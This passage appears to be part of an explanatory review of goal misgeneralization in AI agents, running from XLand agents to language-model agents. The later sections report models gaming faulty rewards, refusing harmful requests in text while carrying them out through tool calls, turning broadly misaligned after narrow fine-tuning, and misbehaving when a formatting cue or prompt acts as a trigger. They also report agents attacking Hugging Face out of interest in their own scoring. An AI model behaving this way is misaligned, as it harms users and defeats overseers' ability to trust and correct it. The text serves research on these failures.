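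AdA also earned reward exactly when it satisfied the stated goal. It could have learned to do what the goal description specifies, or to do whatever earns reward and use the description as a clue. It needs the description in the first trial, because it hasn't earned any reward yet, but in later trials it could rely on its memory of what earned reward. Both goals call for the same behavior in every training and test task, so AdA's scores can't show which one it learned.

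### How far AdA's skills carried

AdA's memory is a Transformer-XL, a network that can look up information from earlier in the episode. It reaches back about 1,800 steps, enough for six of the longest trials. An ordinary recurrent network, which has to compress everything into a running summary, failed to adapt. Giving the recurrent network a similar way to look up the past made up most of the difference.

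The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. It scored higher with more trials on over 80% of 1,000 held-out tasks. It kept improving up to 13 trials, although training episodes had at most six.

DeepMind also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-written tasks, after the people had practiced on 23 others. AdA's median score and the people's rose at similar rates with more trials. The people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence about how fast each learned than about who played better.

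AdA failed the Spacer Tool task, which people could solve. The player must bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so they have to be pushed with a third object. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Demonstrations didn't help, and even a version of AdA with extra training on the hand-written tasks failed. AdA seems to have lacked the necessary skill, and nothing suggests it was pursuing a different goal.

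The scaling experiments are relevant to the claim that goals fall further behind capabilities as agents become more capable. Larger networks, longer memories and a larger pool of training tasks all raised AdA's scores. Network size and memory helped most when AdA had many trials, which suggests that they improved adaptation in particular. But when the training worlds were all empty rooms, networks above a certain size did worse, and when DeepMind held total computation fixed, a medium-sized network did best.

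Since AdA earned reward only by satisfying the stated goal, higher scores also mean that the larger agents satisfied it more often or for longer. That is evidence against a gap between capabilities and goals that widens with size on ordinary tasks. But the researchers didn't classify the remaining failures, so the scores don't show whether competent pursuit of a wrong goal became less common. Suppose a smaller agent fails in 40% of tasks and competently pursues the wrong object in a quarter of those failures. If a larger agent fails in only 20% but does the same in half of those failures, it scores much higher, yet both agents pursue the wrong object in 10% of all tasks.

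### How the curriculum could miss a consistent mistake

The main version of AdA used prioritized level replay, the method that keeps a store of high-regret levels. DeepMind estimated regret from the errors of AdA's value function v in the last trial:

|rₜ + γv(sₜ₊₁) − v(sₜ)|

This number is large when the reward, or the prospect of reward, differs from what the value function predicted. Choosing tasks this way produced much better scores than choosing them at random.

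The regret estimate could fail for an agent that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose AdA always takes the black cube when its goal is the yellow one, and its value function correctly predicts that it will earn nothing. The reward and both value estimates are 0, so the estimated regret is 0, although AdA misses all the available reward. The curriculum would then tend to drop the task that could correct the error. This follows from the formula, and the paper reports no such case. AdA's experimenting reduces the risk, because an agent that tries different objects will sometimes earn a reward it didn't predict.

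### A bias toward the black cube

Two of the hand-written tasks used the same world, with a yellow cube down the right-hand path and a black cube down the left. AdA could see the cube it needed from its starting point, but not from the fork. With few trials, it scored lower when its goal was the yellow cube. It tended to go to the black cube, which earned nothing in that task. DeepMind suggests that AdA had learned in training to prefer black cubes or going left.

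The agent may have a wrong goal, or it may have forgotten where it saw the yellow cube. If it forgot, it would still have to take one of the paths, and it could turn left out of habit. Swapping the cubes would show whether the agent prefers the black cube or turning left. Keeping the yellow cube in view would show whether memory was the problem.

A single demonstration was enough to correct the bias without changing AdA's weights. After a demonstration in which an expert controlled its body, AdA went to the yellow cube in the next trial, so it had the skill to reach the cube. But the demonstration showed AdA exactly where to go, which is more help than it gets from a missing reward.

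### A partner that leads the agent astray

Another DeepMind agent failed to correct itself. It appeared in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), by DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, and again in a peer-reviewed version by Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. The agent moves through generated 3D landscapes with bumpy ground, obstacles and at least four colored spheres. It has to visit the spheres in a cyclic order that changes from task to task and that it can't see. The scoring works like this:

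- The first sphere earns 1 point.
- Each correct next sphere earns 1 point, in either direction around the cycle.
- A wrong sphere costs 1 point, and the agent continues as if that sphere were its first.
- Going back into the sphere it just left earns nothing.

With five spheres, an order chosen at random has a 2/(5 − 1)! = 1 in 12 chance of being correct.

In training, the agent often had a partner, a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The partner came and went during an episode, so remembering its route helped the agent score. The agent earned points only for its own visits, not for following the partner. But its network also had to predict the partner's position, and without this extra task the agent ignored the partner and never learned to score. The prediction task drew the agent's attention to the partner, which may also have made "follow the partner" an easy goal to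 learn.

The agent's skills generalized well beyond its training. It could follow recordings of human players, who moved differently from the bot, in worlds larger than any it had trained in. After a partner left, it kept visiting the spheres in the right order for several times as long as the partner had been there. Following was more robust than remembering, since in the roughest and most cluttered worlds the agent could no longer remember the order but still followed almost perfectly.

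Shah and colleagues paired this agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to an incorrect next sphere. They used worlds with obstacles and five spheres, with 100 random seeds for each kind of partner. The agent kept following the anti-expert and scored far worse than a random policy. Following such a partner for ten sphere visits earns 1 − 9 = −8 points, while standing still earns 0.

The agent could detect its losses because its past reward was one of its inputs. It also didn't need much luck to do better, because after a wrong sphere, a random guess would be right half the time. Either direction counts, so two of the four other spheres are correct.

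### Why the losses didn't change its behavior

*Human-Timescale Adaptation* notes that meta-learning can, in the ideal case, produce an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, with training supplying its initial beliefs. A simple calculation shows how this could leave an agent unable to learn from its losses. Suppose a share q of training partners lead the agent wrong. An agent that follows a good partner still touches a wrong sphere 5% of the time by accident, while one that follows a bad partner loses a point at every sphere after the first. After m losses in a row, the probability that the partner is bad is

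q / (q + (1 − q) × 0.05ᵐ)

| Invented example: bad partners in training | After 1 loss | After 2 losses | After 3 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 98% | over 99% |

An ideal learner would distrust its partner after two losses if 1% of its training partners were bad, but would treat any number of losses as accidents if none were. A real network doesn't follow this formula exactly, and it might need more than 1%, as the mice in the corner game did. But the calculation explains how an agent can receive evidence of its mistake and still not act on it. Shah and colleagues say the original researchers proposed a similar remedy, which was to train with a wider range of partners so that the agent learns whom to copy.

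The curriculum probably contributed too. The researchers measured how much the agent gained from its partner with

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

where E is the partner's score and the A terms are the agent's scores with the partner present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half. An agent that doesn't use its partner scores about 0. One that only follows scores about 0.75, and one that follows and then remembers scores about 1.

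In a small, flat world with four spheres, the agent first learned to follow, then to remember, and finally to find the order by experimenting. At that point it outscored its partner, and CT fell toward 0. In another experiment, the researchers wanted an agent that learns from others, so they enlarged the worlds whenever CT was high. CT stayed high, and the agent never began to experiment. As a result, it got better at navigating the worlds as they became more varied, but it still depended on its partner. Someone would need to pair the experimenting agent with an anti-expert to find out whether independence would have protected the second agent.

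### A wrong goal or a missing skill?

By Shah and colleagues' definition, this is goal misgeneralization only if the agent was capable of achieving the intended goal, and it may not have been. On the simplest tasks with human recordings, the final agent had a CT of 0.85. If it scored no higher with its partner's help than the partner itself did, then its score alone was at most 15% of the partner's. So it was probably bad at finding the order without help, which it needed to do once its partner was wrong.

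The agent's inability to work out the order can't explain why it kept walking into spheres that reduced its score. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained another version without a partner, and it learned to avoid the spheres even though it never worked out the order either. An agent that responded sensibly to its losses could at least have stopped following its partner. Shah and colleagues don't report retraining the agent, which would have shown how quickly it could learn to stop.

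Even with this doubt, the partner-following agent comes closer to what Soares describes than the mice or the CoinRun agents do. Its skill was broader and carried over to unfamiliar landscapes and human partners. Its memory and the record of its losses gave it the information it needed to correct itself. Shah and colleagues also found the failure in an agent that another team had trained for a different purpose. But this is one agent, tested with a partner that was as misleading as possible. The result shows that the gap can occur in an agent that adapts, but it doesn't show that the gap is common in such agents.

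### A test with three targets

AdA never faced a conflict between its stated goal and its reward, and the partner-following agent had no stated goal. A better test would combine the two designs. Suppose an agent like AdA trains on tasks where the object named in its goal is nearly always on the left. In a held-out task, its stated goal is to hold the yellow sphere, which is on the right. Holding the black cube, straight ahead, is what actually earns reward. A purple pyramid is on the left. The agent's choices over several trials would help to show what it had learned to pursue:

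| What the agent pursues | First trial | Later trials |
|---|---|---|
| The stated goal | Yellow sphere | Yellow sphere |
| Reward | Probably the yellow sphere | Black cube, once it has found that the cube earns reward |
| The familiar proxy | Purple pyramid | Purple pyramid |
| Unclear, because it lacks the skill | None of the three | None of the three |

The researchers would have to swap the objects' colors and positions between episodes, so that a preference for black couldn't be mistaken for pursuing reward. They would also need to check that the agent can reach each object when the description, the reward and the usual position all match that object.

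Only the purple pyramid is clearly a wrong target. If the reward signal is faulty, designers would want the agent to follow the description, but if the description is wrong, they might prefer it to learn from the reward. They should decide which they want before they run the test, because otherwise they could call either the yellow sphere or the black cube a success afterward.

The researchers could vary the required skill separately by putting the same three objects in an open room, behind a maze, or at the end of a chain of hidden production rules. If the agent reached fewer objects in the harder versions but chose the same one as often, its skill would have failed to generalize before its goal did. Repeating the test on networks of different sizes, as DeepMind did when measuring AdA's scores, would show whether larger networks choose the proxy more or less often.

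Another version would remove the reward at test time but let the agent keep discovering rules. This would test the argument that the world corrects an agent's beliefs but not its goals.

Researchers wouldn't need DeepMind's computing power for a first attempt. XLand-MiniGrid, an open-source gridworld inspired by XLand, also has goals and production rules, so researchers could change the goal and the difficulty independently. Kinetix, which generates 2D physics puzzles, would need more modification. Its puzzles require very different skills, but they all have the same goal of making a green shape touch a blue one while avoiding red ones.

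## Do agents built on language models show the same gap?

The mice, the CoinRun agents and the XLand agents started from scratch, so they learned about cheese, coins and spheres only by playing. The most general agents of 2025 and 2026 start from a language model. Developers pretrain the model to predict enormous amounts of text, and often images. They then fine-tune it on examples of good answers or actions, and train it by reinforcement learning with rewards based on human ratings or automatic checks. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model has therefore already been trained on text about most of the goals its designers might give it.

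Experiments on agents without prior knowledge can't show whether such knowledge helps goals carry over to new situations, as Millidge expects, or only helps the agent explain those goals.

### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar games

SIMA 2, from Google DeepMind, is the nearest successor to the XLand agents. It sees the screen of a 3D game, uses a virtual keyboard and mouse, and takes instructions in ordinary language. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that the team started with a small version of DeepMind's Gemini model and fine-tuned it on recordings of people playing, along with reasoning and dialogue written by a larger Gemini model. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. Training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

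The team tested SIMA 2 in two games held out of its training. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed tasks in two. It also did much better than SIMA 1 in ASKA, a Viking survival game. People new to these games succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team considers SIMA 2's initial performance close to that of these players, but warns that the players often ran out of time, whereas the agent explored badly. SIMA 2 could also find its way to landmarks in photorealistic worlds that another model, Genie 3, generated as the agent moved.

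Its understanding of instructions also generalized. It followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay training was entirely in English. When told to go to the house colored like a ripe tomato, it inferred that this meant the red one.

Some tasks give weak evidence about goals because they required the agent to stop acting once it had finished, so an agent that reached the right state by accident and carried on would fail. But the main evaluations measure whether the agent succeeded, not what it was pursuing when it failed. They also don't test whether the agent follows an instruction without doing what usually accompanied it in training. For example, if "go to the tree" usually came before chopping it down, a researcher could tell SIMA 2 to stand beside a tree in ASKA and leave it alone. If the agent walked over and started chopping, its skills would have carried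 over to ASKA, but the goal of following the instruction would not.

SIMA 2 can also keep learning without human rewards. One Gemini model proposes tasks, and another watches a video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds of training, it succeeded at all of them and scored higher on average than experienced human players. The same model supplied both the reward and these scores, so the agent could have improved at the tasks or only at getting high scores from that model. A separate test provides better evidence of skill. In it, people gave the agent instructions and it built a shelter within an hour, getting much further through the game than the original SIMA 2. Neither test shows whether the agent's goals would drift over a longer period of learning.

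Pretraining alone gave the agent very little of this skill. Without training on gameplay, the small Gemini model succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. Skills learned in one environment don't automatically carry over to others either. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Sokoban, a simple box-pushing puzzle, helped language-model agents more in a simulated science lab than training in a realistic household did. Planning complexity and the amount of information in each observation mattered more than realism. According to *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), most work on such agents tests them on tasks similar to their training, so we know less about how far their skills generalize than their benchmark scores might suggest.

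### Teaching values before skills

If pretraining gives a model its expectations about how AIs behave, developers might improve its values by adding a stage of training on suitable documents before they train its skills. This stage is called alignment midtraining. Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, generated stories, articles and textbook chapters about AIs facing a choice between good and bad behavior. Models trained on examples of good behavior chose the better action in about 75% of multiple-choice questions, compared with about 60% for models trained on examples of bad behavior.

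OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a larger test, using a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another trained on the same number about badly behaved AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. They scored similarly on difficult science questions and programming problems, so any difference in their behavior probably did not come from a difference in skill.

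| Test | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions like the documents | Good documents helped and bad ones hurt |
| Questions from an AI safety textbook | Same direction, but smaller |
| Seven chat evaluations | Little consistent difference between good and bad documents |
| Agentic evaluations, such as impossible coding tasks | No significant difference on average among the three models |

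The documents had less influence as the tests became less like them. But the documents may never have given the model a goal, which weakens this as evidence for a gap. The model may only have learned to predict the choice made in a certain kind of story. On one chat evaluation, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs behaved better than the one that had read about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the model think more about alignment, and notes that other documents, or more of them, might work better.

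*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) describes a test much closer to the experiment with the cheese and the corner. Models had to choose one of five ships for a trading voyage. The researchers first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested it on voyages where the motives conflicted. They also repeated the fine-tuning with 2% of the examples (164) replaced by ones that favored the opposite motive.

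| Motive in the documents | Choices that fit it after ambiguous fine-tuning | Choices that fit it after 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximize profit | 92% | 46% |

The ambiguous fine-tuning data fit more than one motive, and the documents determined which one the model learned. This supports the optimists' view that a model's existing knowledge can determine which of several goals it learns. But 164 conflicting examples were enough to override 190 million tokens of midtraining (a token is a word or part of a word). In CoinRun, a 2% share of informative levels had a similarly large effect, moving agents toward the intended goal. In the language model, this sensitivity to a few examples would help designers who wanted to remove the motive in the documents, but it would harm those who had let a few bad examples into their data.

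The model with 2% conflicting examples made different choices from the model without them. But when asked about the charter, it still described the rules correctly, and its answers favored them over profit about as often as the other model's did.

A model could come to prefer profit even without conflicting examples. In a further experiment with another model, Baines and colleagues replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous task. When the model answered without reasoning first, it came to prefer profit, and having read about the charter made little difference. When it reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the profitable ship anyway. This is close to what pessimists predicted for a pretrained agent. The reward allowed either motive, so profit isn't a wrong goal in itself, but it would be the wrong goal for a designer who had written the charter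 and assumed the model would follow it.

The models also generalized only partly to charter rules they hadn't practiced, and far less reliably than designers would need. The researchers fine-tuned them on examples that clearly favored the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. The models learned those five with or without midtraining. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

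### Safe answers and unsafe actions

Training can also make a model behave well in conversation without making it behave well as an agent. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues examined models that had learned to exploit faulty rewards in coding tasks and had also become misaligned in other ways. The team then trained these models to be safe, using human feedback on chat-like prompts. According to a summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests but remained at up to 70% of its original rate on some agentic tests.

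Here the models could still act in the agentic tasks, while the correction generalized only partly to them. However, the bad behavior came from a faulty reward, unlike in CoinRun.

The same division shows up within a single response. Agents act through tool calls, commands that run a search, send a message or change a file. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found cases in all six models they tested where the model refused a harmful request in text but carried it out through a tool call. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that 33.6% of models' harmful tool calls came with a written refusal. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, found that some models acted unsafely on up to 66% of the requests they refused in chat.

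One explanation is that these models learned to write refusals without learning to avoid the harm. Refusing in words is then a proxy, and a tool call separates it from the intended goal, as moving the cheese did in the maze experiment. This explanation may not be complete, because when researchers restored the internal signal that normally accompanies a refusal, it reversed only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of five models. Refusing in text can sometimes carry over to tool calls. *Before Retrieval Begins* includes a small pilot in which 80 examples of refusing in plain text, mixed with 80 harmless requests, sometimes reduced harmful tool calls too. In one small model, however, it also made the agent less willing to use its tools for harmless requests.

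Evidence from outside such tests is rarer. One example is an attack by agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed to be driven mainly by interest in how their own test was scored.

### Narrow training can change values broadly

Training on a narrow task can have a broad effect on a model's values, which suggests that goals don't always generalize less far than skills. In work published in *Nature* in 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

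In control experiments, models didn't become broadly misaligned in ordinary tests if they were trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The answers in the teaching examples were identical to the original insecure ones, so insecure code alone wasn't responsible for the misalignment. Betley and colleagues explained that a teacher's request makes the same answer compatible with good intentions. What the model learned therefore seems to have depended on the motive the examples suggested.

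In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding OpenAI's o3-mini for incorrect answers. A reward is a number and doesn't show the model what a malicious answer looks like, so the broad change must have come largely from something the model already contained.

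A correction can also spread as widely as the original fault, at least as far as one study's tests could measure. Wang and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, then found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment in those tests. Other harmless data also worked, even when it had nothing to do with alignment.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a regular relation between the two. Let p be how often a model shows a trait in the domain where it was trained, and q how often it shows the trait elsewhere. Across many training settings, they found approximately

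Φ⁻¹(q) = a + bΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve. If a were −1 and b were 1, a trait that appeared in 50% of answers inside the domain would appear in about 16% outside it, and one that appeared in 84% inside would appear in about 50% outside. Models from the Qwen and Llama families surprisingly fell on the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so it reduced the spread of a trait only by weakening the trait itself. Training only the later layers of the network could change the slope, leaving unsafe behavior strong in its own domain but less common elsewhere.

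These results show that a model's values can change in situations far from those it was trained on, so a wrong value can result from too much generalization as well as too little. They don't show that the intended goal generalizes well, because the designers of a coding assistant would want neither insecure code nor praise for Nazis.

### Corrections that hold only in some contexts

Dubiński and colleagues checked whether common remedies for emergent misalignment remove it or only limit it to certain prompts. In one experiment, they trained a model on the insecure code mixed with helpful and harmless chat answers. Then they asked it general questions, such as how to make money quickly, either normally or with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

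| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The percentages are the share of misaligned answers. GPT-4o passed the normal test even when 90% of its training data was insecure code, but it gave misaligned answers after a small change in formatting. A model could fit the mixed data well by behaving helpfully in chat and badly around code, since none of the examples showed it behaving well around code. More surprisingly, the formatted answers were misaligned even on subjects unrelated to programming. The values generalized across subjects but depended on a superficial feature of the prompt.

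Correcting the model afterward worked better. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chat answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the questions in Python format. This was about ten times its rate on the normal questions, but still very low.

A third remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the bad behavior is expected or allowed, so that it is less likely to adopt the behavior in general. According to the same paper, MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% this way. But the instruction can become a trigger for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly under such an instruction, then repeated the instruction while asking unrelated questions. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when the wrong answers it had trained on came from another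 model, and 11.6% when they were its own. In a different experiment, even instructions with the opposite meaning could bring back an unwanted persona.

These were small fine-tuning experiments, and the researchers knew which cues to try. Developers who don't know what is wrong with their data would have trouble finding the right cues. Passing ordinary tests is therefore only weak evidence that a correction will hold in new situations, much as a high score in CoinRun was weak evidence that the agent had learned to pursue the coin.

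### What pretraining changes

Unlike a network trained only on CoinRun, a language model has been trained on text about thousands of villains, which seems to be why training it on a little bad advice can change its behavior so much. Wang and colleagues found patterns of internal activity in GPT-4o that corresponded to kinds of characters, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar patterns in four other models and searched a million web documents for text that activated them. The search repeatedly turned up stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power.

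Fine-tuning can therefore select a set of values the model already learned in pretraining, whereas a mouse in a maze has to learn its goal from whatever earned reward. If the mouse learns to prefer the corner, we shouldn't expect it to become worse in every other respect, or expect 200 good examples to correct all its habits at once. The speed of these changes in language models is very weak evidence about agents trained from scratch.

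Pretraining also changes the order in which an agent acquires goals and skills. Gemini could presumably explain what a campfire is long before SIMA 2 could build one, whereas in CoinRun the same reward taught the agent both where to go and how to get there. If a language-model agent pursues the wrong goal, the cause might be its pretraining text, a few bad examples in fine-tuning, or a faulty reward. Experimenters can rule out most of these causes in a maze, so maze experiments are easier to interpret but less representative of how people now build agents.

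Later training can also affect earlier goals differently. Early goals persisted in Brown and Young's maze agents, but a few conflicting examples overrode the motives that Baines and colleagues had instilled. This may be because the examples directly opposed the old motives, rather than because of pretraining.

Finally, most of these studies don't measure goal misgeneralization. In emergent misalignment experiments, another model usually grades answers to questions such as what the AI would do if it ruled the world. A malicious answer may reveal a disposition, but it doesn't show that the model would competently pursue a malicious goal over many steps. The ship experiment comes closer because it records choices between two motives, but each choice takes a single step. SIMA 2 acts over many steps in unfamiliar worlds, but its main tests don't offer it a rival goal.
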